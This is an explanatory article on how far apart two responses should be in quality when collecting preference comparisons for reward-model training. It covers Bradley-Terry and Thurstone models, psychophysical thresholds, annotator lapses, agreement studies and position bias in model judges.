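# How far apart two compared responses should be for reward learning

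## What a comparison tells a reward model, and what "gap" means

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text with a single number, meant to predict how much people would like that text as an answer to a given request. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and people are too slow to judge every answer a language model produces during training. Instead, people judge a sample of answers, the developers fit the reward model to those judgements, and the reward model scores the rest.

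The judgements are usually comparisons. A judge reads a request, called the prompt, and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Whoever collects the comparisons has to decide which two responses to compare. They might be almost equally good, or one might be excellent and the other useless. Researchers have given conflicting advice on how large the difference in quality should be, partly because they use the word "gap" for several different things.

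### From labels to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model already tuned on good example answers. The model produces two responses to each prompt, and a labeller marks one as preferred. The reward model often begins as a copy of the same language model, with an extra layer on top that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher.

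A judge picks one of two responses without giving either a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that people make these choices under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In much current work, a language model judges instead of a person.

Developers use the finished scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they produce several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that this needs only the right order, since any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores picks the same winner. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from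 the starting model, so the sizes of the differences matter too. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues work from, the trained model's odds of producing one response over another are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO trains the language model itself on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A reward is still there implicitly:

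$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. A response has a positive implicit reward when the model in training gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

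### The Bradley-Terry formula

Getting from choices to scores takes some assumption about how quality produces choices. Nearly everyone uses a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If responses A and B have qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(q_A - q_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)}}$$

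where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. (Thurstone's older model does the same job with a normal curve.)

This formula measures quality in logits. The odds that A wins are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, and the natural logarithm of those odds is the gap, $q_A - q_B$. If a judge prefers A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 logits. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

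| Quality gap (logits) | Odds for the better response | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The curve flattens quickly. Going from 0 to 2 logits adds 38 percentage points to the preference rate, and going from 3 to 5 adds about 4.

To train a reward model, developers replace the unknown qualities with the model's scores and look for the network parameters that make the collected labels most probable. This means minimizing a loss, which for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ is the loser's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a model trained this way as the canonical reward model.

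The label in this loss records only which response won. A win by 0.5 logits and a win by 5 logits look identical in the dataset, so the network has to infer the size of a gap from how often responses of one kind beat responses of another. This is easy in a chess league, where the same players meet repeatedly. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. The network can therefore learn that one response is 0.5 logits better than another only from many pairs of similar responses, in which the same kind of response won about 62% of the time.

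Comparisons also can't determine the absolute level of quality, however many are collected. Adding 100 to every response's quality leaves every difference, and so every preference rate, unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences between responses to a prompt if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and only gaps between scores are meaningful. When judges only compare responses to the same prompt, their labels don't determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another.

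Even a gap measured in logits depends on the judges. Sun and colleagues write the chance of a correct label as $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the underlying difference and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) is the annotators' ability. At $\beta = 0$ the labels are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect accuracy. The gap in logits is the product $\beta\,\Delta r$, so the same pair of essays could be 0.5 logits apart for hurried crowd workers and 2 logits apart for specialists.

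### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose one prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true qualities of 0, 0.5, 2 and 5 logits for a fixed pool of judges. The four responses form six pairs.

| Pair | Quality gap (logits) | Rate at which judges prefer the better response | Labels in 1,000 that favour the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 62% | 378 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 82% | 182 |
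| A and C | 2 | 88% | 119 |
| C and D | 3 | 95% | 47 |
| B and D | 4.5 | 98.9% | 11 |
| A and D | 5 | 99.3% | 7 |

Suppose we can afford only one label. If we compare A and B, the label will favour A more than a third of the time even though B is better, and the reward model will then train on a mistake. If we compare A and D, the label will almost certainly be correct, but anyone who glanced at the two responses could have predicted it. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens the second comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which offers little insight into the strength of either.

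The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same tension in terms of what the reward model learns. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may support only coarse preferences about format or when to refuse, not finer ones about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses in a pair are too similar, labels become noisy and expensive.

### Close, wide and moderate

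Researchers disagree about how far apart the two responses should be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends close pairs because near-ties are the most ambiguous and so the most worth asking about. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends wide pairs because a large difference gives a less noisy signal than a comparison of two similarly strong answers. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) also used wide pairs, generating 64 responses to a prompt and training on the best and the worst. Shen and colleagues argue for moderate differences, using Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from an observation.

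These recommendations serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Zhao and Jun want the correct order for every pair in a fixed pool, so they need no more labels for a pair once its order is beyond reasonable doubt, even if the size of its gap is still very uncertain. Pace and colleagues get their new labels from an existing preference model, and no person checks them. Their method therefore needs pairs that the model is unlikely to mislabel, and it is sensible to look for these at the extremes of a large sample.

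What remains of the conflict has a lot to do with the word "gap".

### Three quantities under one name

The first is the quality gap, the difference $q_A - q_B$ that governs how judges choose. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers infer it from repeated votes on the same pair, ratings by a strong language model, scores from a separate reward model, or the knowledge that a better model wrote one of the responses. These stand-ins don't all measure the same thing. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the difference in capability between the two models that wrote the responses from the difference in quality within a particular pair. On average, a larger difference in capability comes with a larger difference in quality. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred solutions and a 3-billion-parameter model the rejected ones, the solutions differed by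 an average of 0.96 points on a five-point rating of how well each reasoning step follows from the last. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred solutions, the average difference was 2 points. But Lee and colleagues note that two pairs from the same two models "can differ enormously". An experiment that uses a stronger model to write the preferred responses therefore widens the average gap in the dataset, but not necessarily the gap in any given pair.

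The second quantity is the predicted gap, the difference between the scores that the current reward model gives the two responses. It changes during training, and early on it can be far from the true gap. Suppose that a half-trained reward model scores the four responses in the example at 1.0, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0. A rule that selects the closest pair will choose A and C, with a predicted gap of 0.1. Their true gap is 2 logits, and the label will be right 88% of the time. A rule meant to find near-ties has therefore selected a fairly clear comparison that the reward model had failed to learn.

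The difference between the true gap and the predicted gap matters when choosing between close and wide pairs. The case against close pairs is that their labels are noisy, and noise depends on the true gap. Much of the case for them is that the reward model cannot yet predict which response is better. The predicted gap indicates this, together with some measure of the prediction's uncertainty, which Zhao and Jun include. If a pair's true gap is large but its predicted gap is small, both arguments favor labeling it.

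Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found this confusion in work on DPO and related methods. Some papers recommended choosing pairs with a large explicit margin, the difference in scores from a separate reward model. Others recommended a small implicit margin, the difference in implicit reward under the language model in training. The two rules could conflict on the same pair. It is still consistent to want a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, because the first stands in for the true gap and the second is a predicted gap. Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one and choose the pairs with the largest result.

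The separate reward model can be wrong, though. In one example from Huang and colleagues, it scored the correct response 6.2 lower than the other, while the language model in training scored the correct response 5.5 higher. Because the two gaps have opposite signs, subtracting one from the other would give the pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would make it look like excellent training data. Huang and colleagues ignore the signs, which gives 0.7 instead.

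That kind of disagreement is not rare. *Less is More* (2025), another paper on choosing preference data, reports a notably weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model. It also reports that a pair built to have the widest possible margin under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results. Given this evidence, I would check which model produced the scores in any experiment before treating a "wide" gap as a fact about the responses.

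The third quantity, content distance, is how much two responses differ overall, including in ways that don't affect quality. Researchers often measure it as the distance between the responses' embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes two pairs in which people would clearly prefer one response, though the second pair is far closer in content. In the first, the preferred response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies, so the texts have almost nothing in common. In the second, the responses are nearly identical solutions to a coding problem, but a single logical error makes one of them entirely wrong. In the running example, D could be C with one faulty line repaired, which would change the text very little but create a quality gap of 3 logits. A and B could be two failed answers that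 don't share a sentence but differ in quality by only 0.5 logits.

Shen and colleagues' advice depends on distinguishing these meanings of "gap". They recommend a moderate gap in predicted reward, which keeps the predicted preference rate away from 0 and 1, and a large difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Someone who took "moderate gap" to mean that the texts should be similar would go against the second recommendation.

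## How a quality difference becomes a choice

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often judges prefer the better response, but it doesn't explain why a competent judge would ever prefer the worse one. Psychologists began studying such mistakes in the nineteenth century by having people compare weights and lights. We can also use their explanation to work out where the formula is likely to fail.

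### From noticeable differences to a smooth curve

In the 1840s Ernst Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. The smallest increase they could notice was a constant fraction of the starting amount. If the fraction is a tenth, someone who can barely tell 110 grams from 100 can barely tell 1,100 grams from 1,000. Psychologists call this rule Weber's law and the smallest noticeable increase the just noticeable difference.

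In 1860, Gustav Fechner published a scale of sensation built from similar measurements. According to Fechner's law, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of a weight adds the same amount to how heavy it feels. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) shows that Fechner needed only the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends on their ratio to reach this law. He didn't need to add up just noticeable differences, as many later writers thought he had. Neither law applies directly to chatbot responses, since a response has no physical magnitude to take the logarithm of. But we can measure how different two things seem by how often people can tell them apart.

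That requires deciding what counts as telling two weights apart, because people who repeatedly compare the same two similar weights don't always give the same answer. Fechner formally defined the just noticeable difference as the smallest increase that people judge correctly every time. Yet Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that he thought Weber's law held for any success rate above one half, and that the fraction in the law shrinks as the chosen success rate approaches one half. The size of a just noticeable difference therefore depends partly on convention. The usual choice is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the difference in weight that produces it is called the discrimination threshold.

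The psychometric function is the smooth, rising curve of success rate plotted against the size of the difference. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) defines a threshold as a specific point on this curve. The curve doesn't jump at that point, and smaller differences still affect choices. On the Bradley-Terry curve, a gap of half the threshold, about 0.55 logits, means the better response is preferred 63% of the time.

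Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), tested whether people can respond to differences that they don't notice. Using a modified post-office scale, they pressed on a fingertip and then either added a small weight and removed it, or removed the weight and put it back. A shuffled pack of cards determined the order. The subject had to say which order it was and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that answering at all seemed nonsensical. If differences below some threshold had no effect on judgement, his answers about them should have been wrong half the time.

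Peirce reported a confidence of 0 on 706 trials and was right on 436 of them, or 62%. This is also the rate for a gap of 0.5 logits, like the one between A and B in the running example. With lighter weights, Jastrow was right on 67% of his zero-confidence trials. His result is harder to interpret, because in some sessions he had unconsciously kept count of how often each order had come up and used this in his answers. The two authors were also the only subjects. Still, Peirce's result alone is hard to reconcile with a threshold below which people can only guess. It suggests that annotators who feel they are guessing between two responses may still choose the better one more often than not.

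In an early use of the logit, the same paper reported that average confidence was roughly proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ was the probability of being right.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained the shape of the curve in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He wanted a method that would work for handwriting, children's drawings and school compositions as well as for weights. Because one person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions, he concluded that an item doesn't always make the same impression.

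Suppose a judge reads response A. The quality that the judge perceives on this occasion is

$$Q_A = q_A + \varepsilon_A$$

where $q_A$ is the average impression that A makes and $\varepsilon_A$ is the error this time. The judge may be tired, or may overlook a flaw. The errors average zero and follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. Response B has its own average $q_B$, error $\varepsilon_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$. "True quality" in this model means the average impression, so a flaw that every judge misses doesn't lower it.

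The judge picks whichever response seems better at that moment. The choice therefore depends only on whether the perceived difference is positive or negative:

$$D = Q_A - Q_B = (q_A - q_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

On average, $D$ equals the quality gap. If A is better, the judge wrongly picks B whenever the errors favour B by more than the gap.

How often that happens depends on how much $D$ varies. Its variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance:

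$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. Since the difference between two jointly normal quantities is also normal,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma_D}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone's law is the same equation solved for the gap, $q_A - q_B = z\,\sigma_D$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed preference rate. For a rate of 75%, $z$ is 0.674. A pair is at the discrimination threshold when its gap is 0.674 standard deviations of the difference.

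Thurstone made the normal curve part of his scale's definition. He spaced the items so that the errors were normally distributed, then checked whether the distance between two items stayed the same when he calculated it through different third items. He reported in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the errors were reasonably close to normal in most of his experiments, but not for certain stimuli.

The full law has too many unknowns to be practical. Each item has an average and a standard deviation, and each pair has its own correlation, so there are always more unknowns than observed preference rates. Thurstone set out five cases with successively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every item and no correlation between errors. Then $\sigma_D = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and

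$$q_A - q_B = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma z$$

The 75% threshold in Case V is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.674$, or about 0.95 standard deviations of a single item's error. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) notes that the correlations between items' errors need only be equal, not zero. A correlation common to all pairs multiplies every $\sigma_D$ by the same factor, which changes only the unit of measurement.

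Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley-Terry model involves the same simplification, since the preference rate depends only on the quality gap between the two responses.

### Two responses that share most of their text

The correlation between errors varies between pairs of responses. Suppose two answers to a programming question contain the same long explanation and nearly the same code, but one has a faulty line. A judge who is too impressed by the explanation will overrate both answers equally, so the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other and doesn't affect the choice.

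For example, two pairs of responses might each have a quality gap of 0.5, with the error for each response having a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. The responses in the first pair are unrelated. In the second pair, 80% of the error variance comes from shared text, so the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

| | Unrelated responses | Responses that share most of their text |
|---|---|---|
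| Variance of the difference | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Gap in standard deviations of the difference | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Rate at which judges prefer the better response | 64% | 79% |
| Gap in logits implied by that rate | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Gap needed for a 75% preference | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The quality gap is the same in both columns, but judges detect it much more reliably when the responses share text. The example works only if judges can assess the part that differs. If few of them can tell whether the changed line is correct, most of the error will come from that line and little of it will cancel.

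Errors can be correlated for reasons other than shared text. Thurstone gives the example of someone who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood and overrates both. He also describes a contrast effect, in which one unusually fine sample makes the other look worse. The errors are then negatively correlated, which increases the variance of the difference. He expected this effect to be slight for complex items such as handwriting.

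A single score for each response can't capture these differences between pairs. Suppose a third response, with unrelated text, is as good as the worse programming answer. Judges would split 50–50 between those two equal responses and would prefer the better programming answer to the third response 64% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula would then predict 64% between the two programming answers as well. The actual rate is 79%, and no choice of three scores reproduces all three rates. A gap in logits therefore partly reflects how easy the two responses are to compare.

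### The normal and logistic curves

Thurstone's curve is normal and the Bradley-Terry curve is logistic. Tsukida and Gupta explain that changing only the distribution of the errors turns the first model into the second. If each response's error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one, the difference between two independent errors follows a logistic distribution.

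We can put the normal and logistic curves on a common scale by matching them at a 75% preference, which is 0.674 standard deviations on the normal curve and 1.10 logits on the logistic curve. One standard deviation of the difference is then about 1.63 logits.

| Gap (logits) | Wrong labels in 1,000, logistic curve | Wrong labels in 1,000, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 378 | 379 |
| 1.1 | 250 | 250 |
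| 2 | 119 | 110 |
| 3 | 47 | 33 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 |

For close pairs, the choice of curve hardly matters. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), models fitted with the two curves are usually very similar in practice. Treutwein and Strasburger find it difficult to tell from data which of the common curves fits better, and use the logistic for convenience.

The logistic and normal curves diverge when the quality gap is large. At 5 logits, the logistic curve predicts about six times as many mistakes as the normal curve, and at 7 logits about a hundred times as many. The choice of curve also changes the estimated gap. If judges prefer one response 99% of the time, the estimate is 4.6 logits with the logistic curve and 3.8 on the same scale with the normal curve. At 99.9%, the estimates are 6.9 and 5.0. A reported gap of 7 logits may therefore depend heavily on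 the assumed curve.

Thousands of labels on pairs with a very large quality difference could in principle show which curve is closer to the truth. But on such pairs, labelers' ordinary slips can easily outnumber the mistakes either curve describes.

### Lapses

Judges sometimes click the wrong button or stop paying attention. A lapse is a choice made at random for such a reason, however large the gap. If lapses happen at a rate $\ell$, and the judge otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry curve, then

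$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = (1-\ell)\,\sigma(q_A - q_B) + \frac{\ell}{2}$$

The last term is $\ell/2$ because a random choice favours A half the time. As A gets better, $\sigma(q_A-q_B)$ approaches 1 and the preference rate approaches $1-\ell/2$. With a lapse rate of 4%, the preference rate never rises above 98%.

Lapses barely affect close pairs. A 4% lapse rate lowers a 75% preference to 74%. It raises the number of wrong labels from 7 to 26 in 1,000 for A and D in the running example, which are 5 logits apart. Beyond about 4 logits, most wrong labels come from lapses. Lapses also make the two curves harder to tell apart. With the same lapse rate, the normal curve would give 21 wrong labels in 1,000 at 5 logits instead of 26.

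Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* (2001) shows how much one lapse can distort a fitted curve that doesn't allow for lapses. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials in a visual task. On the last trial of the easiest block, the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. That one answer reduces the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve put the chance of an error in that block near zero, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the error less improbable. When the fit includes a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost what it was before the blink. A reward model's loss is also sensitive to confident mistakes, so lapses can affect its scores.

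Researchers expect lapses to be rare in sensory experiments. Wichmann and Hill allow wrong answers at very large differences on at most 6% of trials, which corresponds to $\ell = 12\%$ in the formula above because half of random choices are right. They write that an observer with a higher rate needs more encouragement or possibly should be replaced. Treutwein and Strasburger suggest 0 to 5% as the likely range. These guidelines are for short laboratory tasks and may not apply to people comparing two long responses, who have more opportunities to lose concentration.

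### Where the assumptions fail

Thurstone doubted that all items are equally hard to judge. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) describes three handwriting samples. The first two are easy to assess, and the second is clearly better than the first. The third is as good as the second on average, but judges disagree widely about it. Thurstone estimated that judges would prefer the second sample to the first perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, but the third to the first only 70 or 80% of the time, even though the quality gap is the same. He thought English compositions were unlikely to be similar enough in ambiguity for equal gaps to produce equal preference rates, and there is little reason to expect chatbot responses to be more uniform. Judges could easily disagree more about a long technical argument than about a short factual answer.

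Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce this pattern. If judges prefer the second sample to the first 92% of the time and the third to the first 75% of the time, the formula implies that they should prefer the second to the third 79% of the time, when in fact they would be evenly divided.

The pattern also violates a condition that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, call strong stochastic transitivity. If judges prefer X to Y at least half the time, and Y to Z at least half the time, they should prefer X to Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Judges prefer Thurstone's third sample to his second 50% of the time, and his second to his first 92% of the time, so they should prefer the third to the first at least 92% of the time. They do so only 75% of the time. Fang and colleagues cite recent work that questions this condition in real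 applications and replaces it with a weaker one, which requires only that judges prefer X to Z at least half the time. Thurstone's samples satisfy the weaker condition.

Even the weaker condition can fail when quality has several dimensions. Suppose one third of the judges care most about accuracy and rank three responses A, B, C. Another third care most about brevity and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care most about tone and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle that no single score can represent. More precise instructions might help. Thurstone noted that handwriting samples would be ordered differently if people judged legibility instead of general excellence, so an experimenter has to specify the attribute.

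Disagreement between groups also makes it harder to tell whether a pair is close. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A by 3 logits and 30% prefer B by 3 logits. Together they choose A 68% of the time, which looks like a gap of 0.76 logits. A researcher who saw only the combined rate would call this a close pair with noisy labels, although every judge finds the choice easy. More labels would estimate the 68% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the two groups. Even if both groups felt more strongly, the combined rate couldn't rise above 70%. Lapses produce a similar ceiling, but for a different reason. Thurstone recognized the problem of divided groups and limited his law to groups that aren't split by prejudices about particular features of the items.

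Fang and colleagues describe a mixture model that gives each group its own set of scores and averages the groups' preference rates. Such models are very hard to analyse. Researchers can also test whether strong stochastic transitivity holds, but this is easiest when the same items are compared repeatedly, and responses in reward-modelling datasets rarely are.

Some recent reward models come closer to Thurstone's original picture. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over ratings instead of a single score. The distribution can be wide for an ambiguous response, or have two peaks when judges disagree. The paper reports 2.9 to 7.4% higher accuracy than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that the distributions match how judges vary. The model also treats the two responses'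 ratings as independent, which leaves out the errors that responses have in common when they share text.

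## How often annotators and model judges are wrong at each gap

The Bradley-Terry curve gives the share of wrong labels for a pair whose gap we know. In a real dataset the gaps are unknown and vary from pair to pair, but we can still estimate the share of wrong labels by assuming a distribution of gaps or by checking labels against other labels.

### Random pairs from one model

Developers often get a pair by sampling two responses from the same language model. Sun and colleagues calculate how accurate the labels would be if the qualities of such responses followed a normal distribution. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of quality and $\beta$ the annotator's skill. The expected share of correct labels is then the average of the annotator's success rate over all the gaps that two random responses can have:

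$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta\,|r_1-r_2|)\big]$$

This average depends on the annotator's skill and the spread of quality only through their product, $\beta s$, because doubling either one doubles every gap in logits. If the annotator guesses or all the responses are equally good, the product is zero, and increasing the other factor doesn't help.

About 73%, 83% and 88% of labels would be correct when $\beta^2s^2$ is 1, 4 and 10, if $s^2$ is the variance of a single response's quality. Sun and colleagues define $s^2$ this way but report about 67%, 78% and 84%. Their figures would hold if $s^2$ were the variance of the gap in quality between two responses, which is twice as large when the responses are independent.

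Accuracy rises slowly as the standard deviation of the gap increases, because random sampling keeps producing near-ties. When the standard deviation is 2 logits, 78% of labels are correct. About 42% of pairs then fall below the discrimination threshold of 1.1 logits, and these pairs produce 70% of the wrong labels. A single pair reaches 95% accuracy at a gap of 3 logits, but reaching 95% across randomly sampled pairs would take a standard deviation of about 11 logits.

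Sun and colleagues use this calculation to argue for comparing responses to different prompts, because those responses vary more in quality. The calculation leaves out lapses and biases, so real labels are probably less accurate than it implies.

### Stated strength of preference

Many annotation forms ask how much better the preferred response is. If annotators' answers reflect the actual gap in quality, labels marked "slightly better" should be less reliable than labels marked "much better".

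*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

We can convert the results into rough gaps. If someone independently picks the response they generally prefer with probability $p$ on each of two occasions, their two choices match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$.

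| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Implied $p$ | Implied gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 1.7 |

The two rates differ by 15 percentage points in the expected direction, but the sample is tiny and the standard error is about 11 points. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change of mind and lower both rates. Even so, they changed their minds about a quarter of the "much better" verdicts within three days, so a strongly worded preference doesn't guarantee a wide gap. Of the 673 preferences that weren't ties, the researchers used only the 291 clear ones to train and test their reward model.

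Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a much larger check in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators judge the same pair and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which all the others preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others on 96.35% of 3,236 votes when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and on all 3,929 votes when it was higher.

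These rates are high partly because the test excludes cases in which the other annotators disagree with each other. That exclusion doesn't fully explain why nobody dissented on the stronger preferences. If annotators chose at random on just 1% of votes, about 20 of the 3,929 should have gone the other way. The released data may already omit votes or pairs with strong disagreement. The contrast between weak and strong preferences is therefore better evidence than the rates themselves.

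Khorasani and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether a difference in quality is larger or just easier to judge. The same problem arose with Thurstone's handwriting samples.

*ResponseRank* (2025) compared several signs of a wide gap other than people's own ratings, using MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Using agreement among the four annotators to measure how strong a preference was improved a reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The time annotators took to respond worked poorly as a measure, perhaps because a long or technical answer takes longer to read however good it is.

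### Systems of similar and different quality

We can also compare agreement on outputs from systems close in quality with agreement on outputs from systems far apart. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Five experts ranked three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes. A language model also scored each report on relevance, coverage and citations.

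| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Expert and model agree |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best, third-best and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts could declare ties, so the chance rate isn't 50%. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever only one expert declared a tie. Relaxing that rule raised overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, so most disagreements involved a tie rather than opposite preferences.

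When the systems were far apart, the model agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. Noise in the experts' choices could explain this, since a model can often agree with people even if their choices are inconsistent. Ignoring ties, suppose each expert independently prefers the better system's report 84% of the time. Two experts will then agree about 73% of the time, but a judge that always picks the better system's report will agree with each expert 84% of the time. Hwang and colleagues found almost exactly these two rates.

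The results for individual pairs of systems rest on few comparisons. Six systems form fifteen pairs, so an even split of the study's 600 pairwise judgements would give each pair about 40. The best and worst systems also differ in design. Even the best system sometimes writes a poor report, so the table shows how agreement changes with the average gap between systems, not with the gap between two particular reports.

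### Model judges and the order of the responses

Researchers often test a model judge by showing it the same two responses in both orders. If one response is better and the judge changes its verdict when the order changes, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that does this on half of all pairs therefore gets at least a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

A fixed preference for one position affects close pairs the most, because a wide gap outweighs it. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry curve but adds 1 logit to whichever response comes first. If it judges each pair in both orders and the two verdicts are otherwise independent, they will conflict on 58% of pairs with a gap of 0.5 logits, 29% at 2 logits and 2% at 5 logits.

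Some experiments fit this pattern. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, who found that position bias was strongest when the quality gap was small. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested the relationship on pairs of scientific papers, using the difference in their review scores as a stand-in for the gap. The judge was more consistent when the scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. The researchers deliberately chose papers of very different quality, and with few close pairs, a stronger relationship would have been hard to detect. Review scores are also a noisy measure of quality.

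The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test of three models on 1,120 pairs of answers. When the order of the two answers was swapped, verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied close pairs in more detail in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarized 200 *Guardian* science articles, and four model judges compared the summaries. To keep length from deciding the comparisons, the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. Judges that had to choose a winner still changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order of the two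 summaries was reversed.

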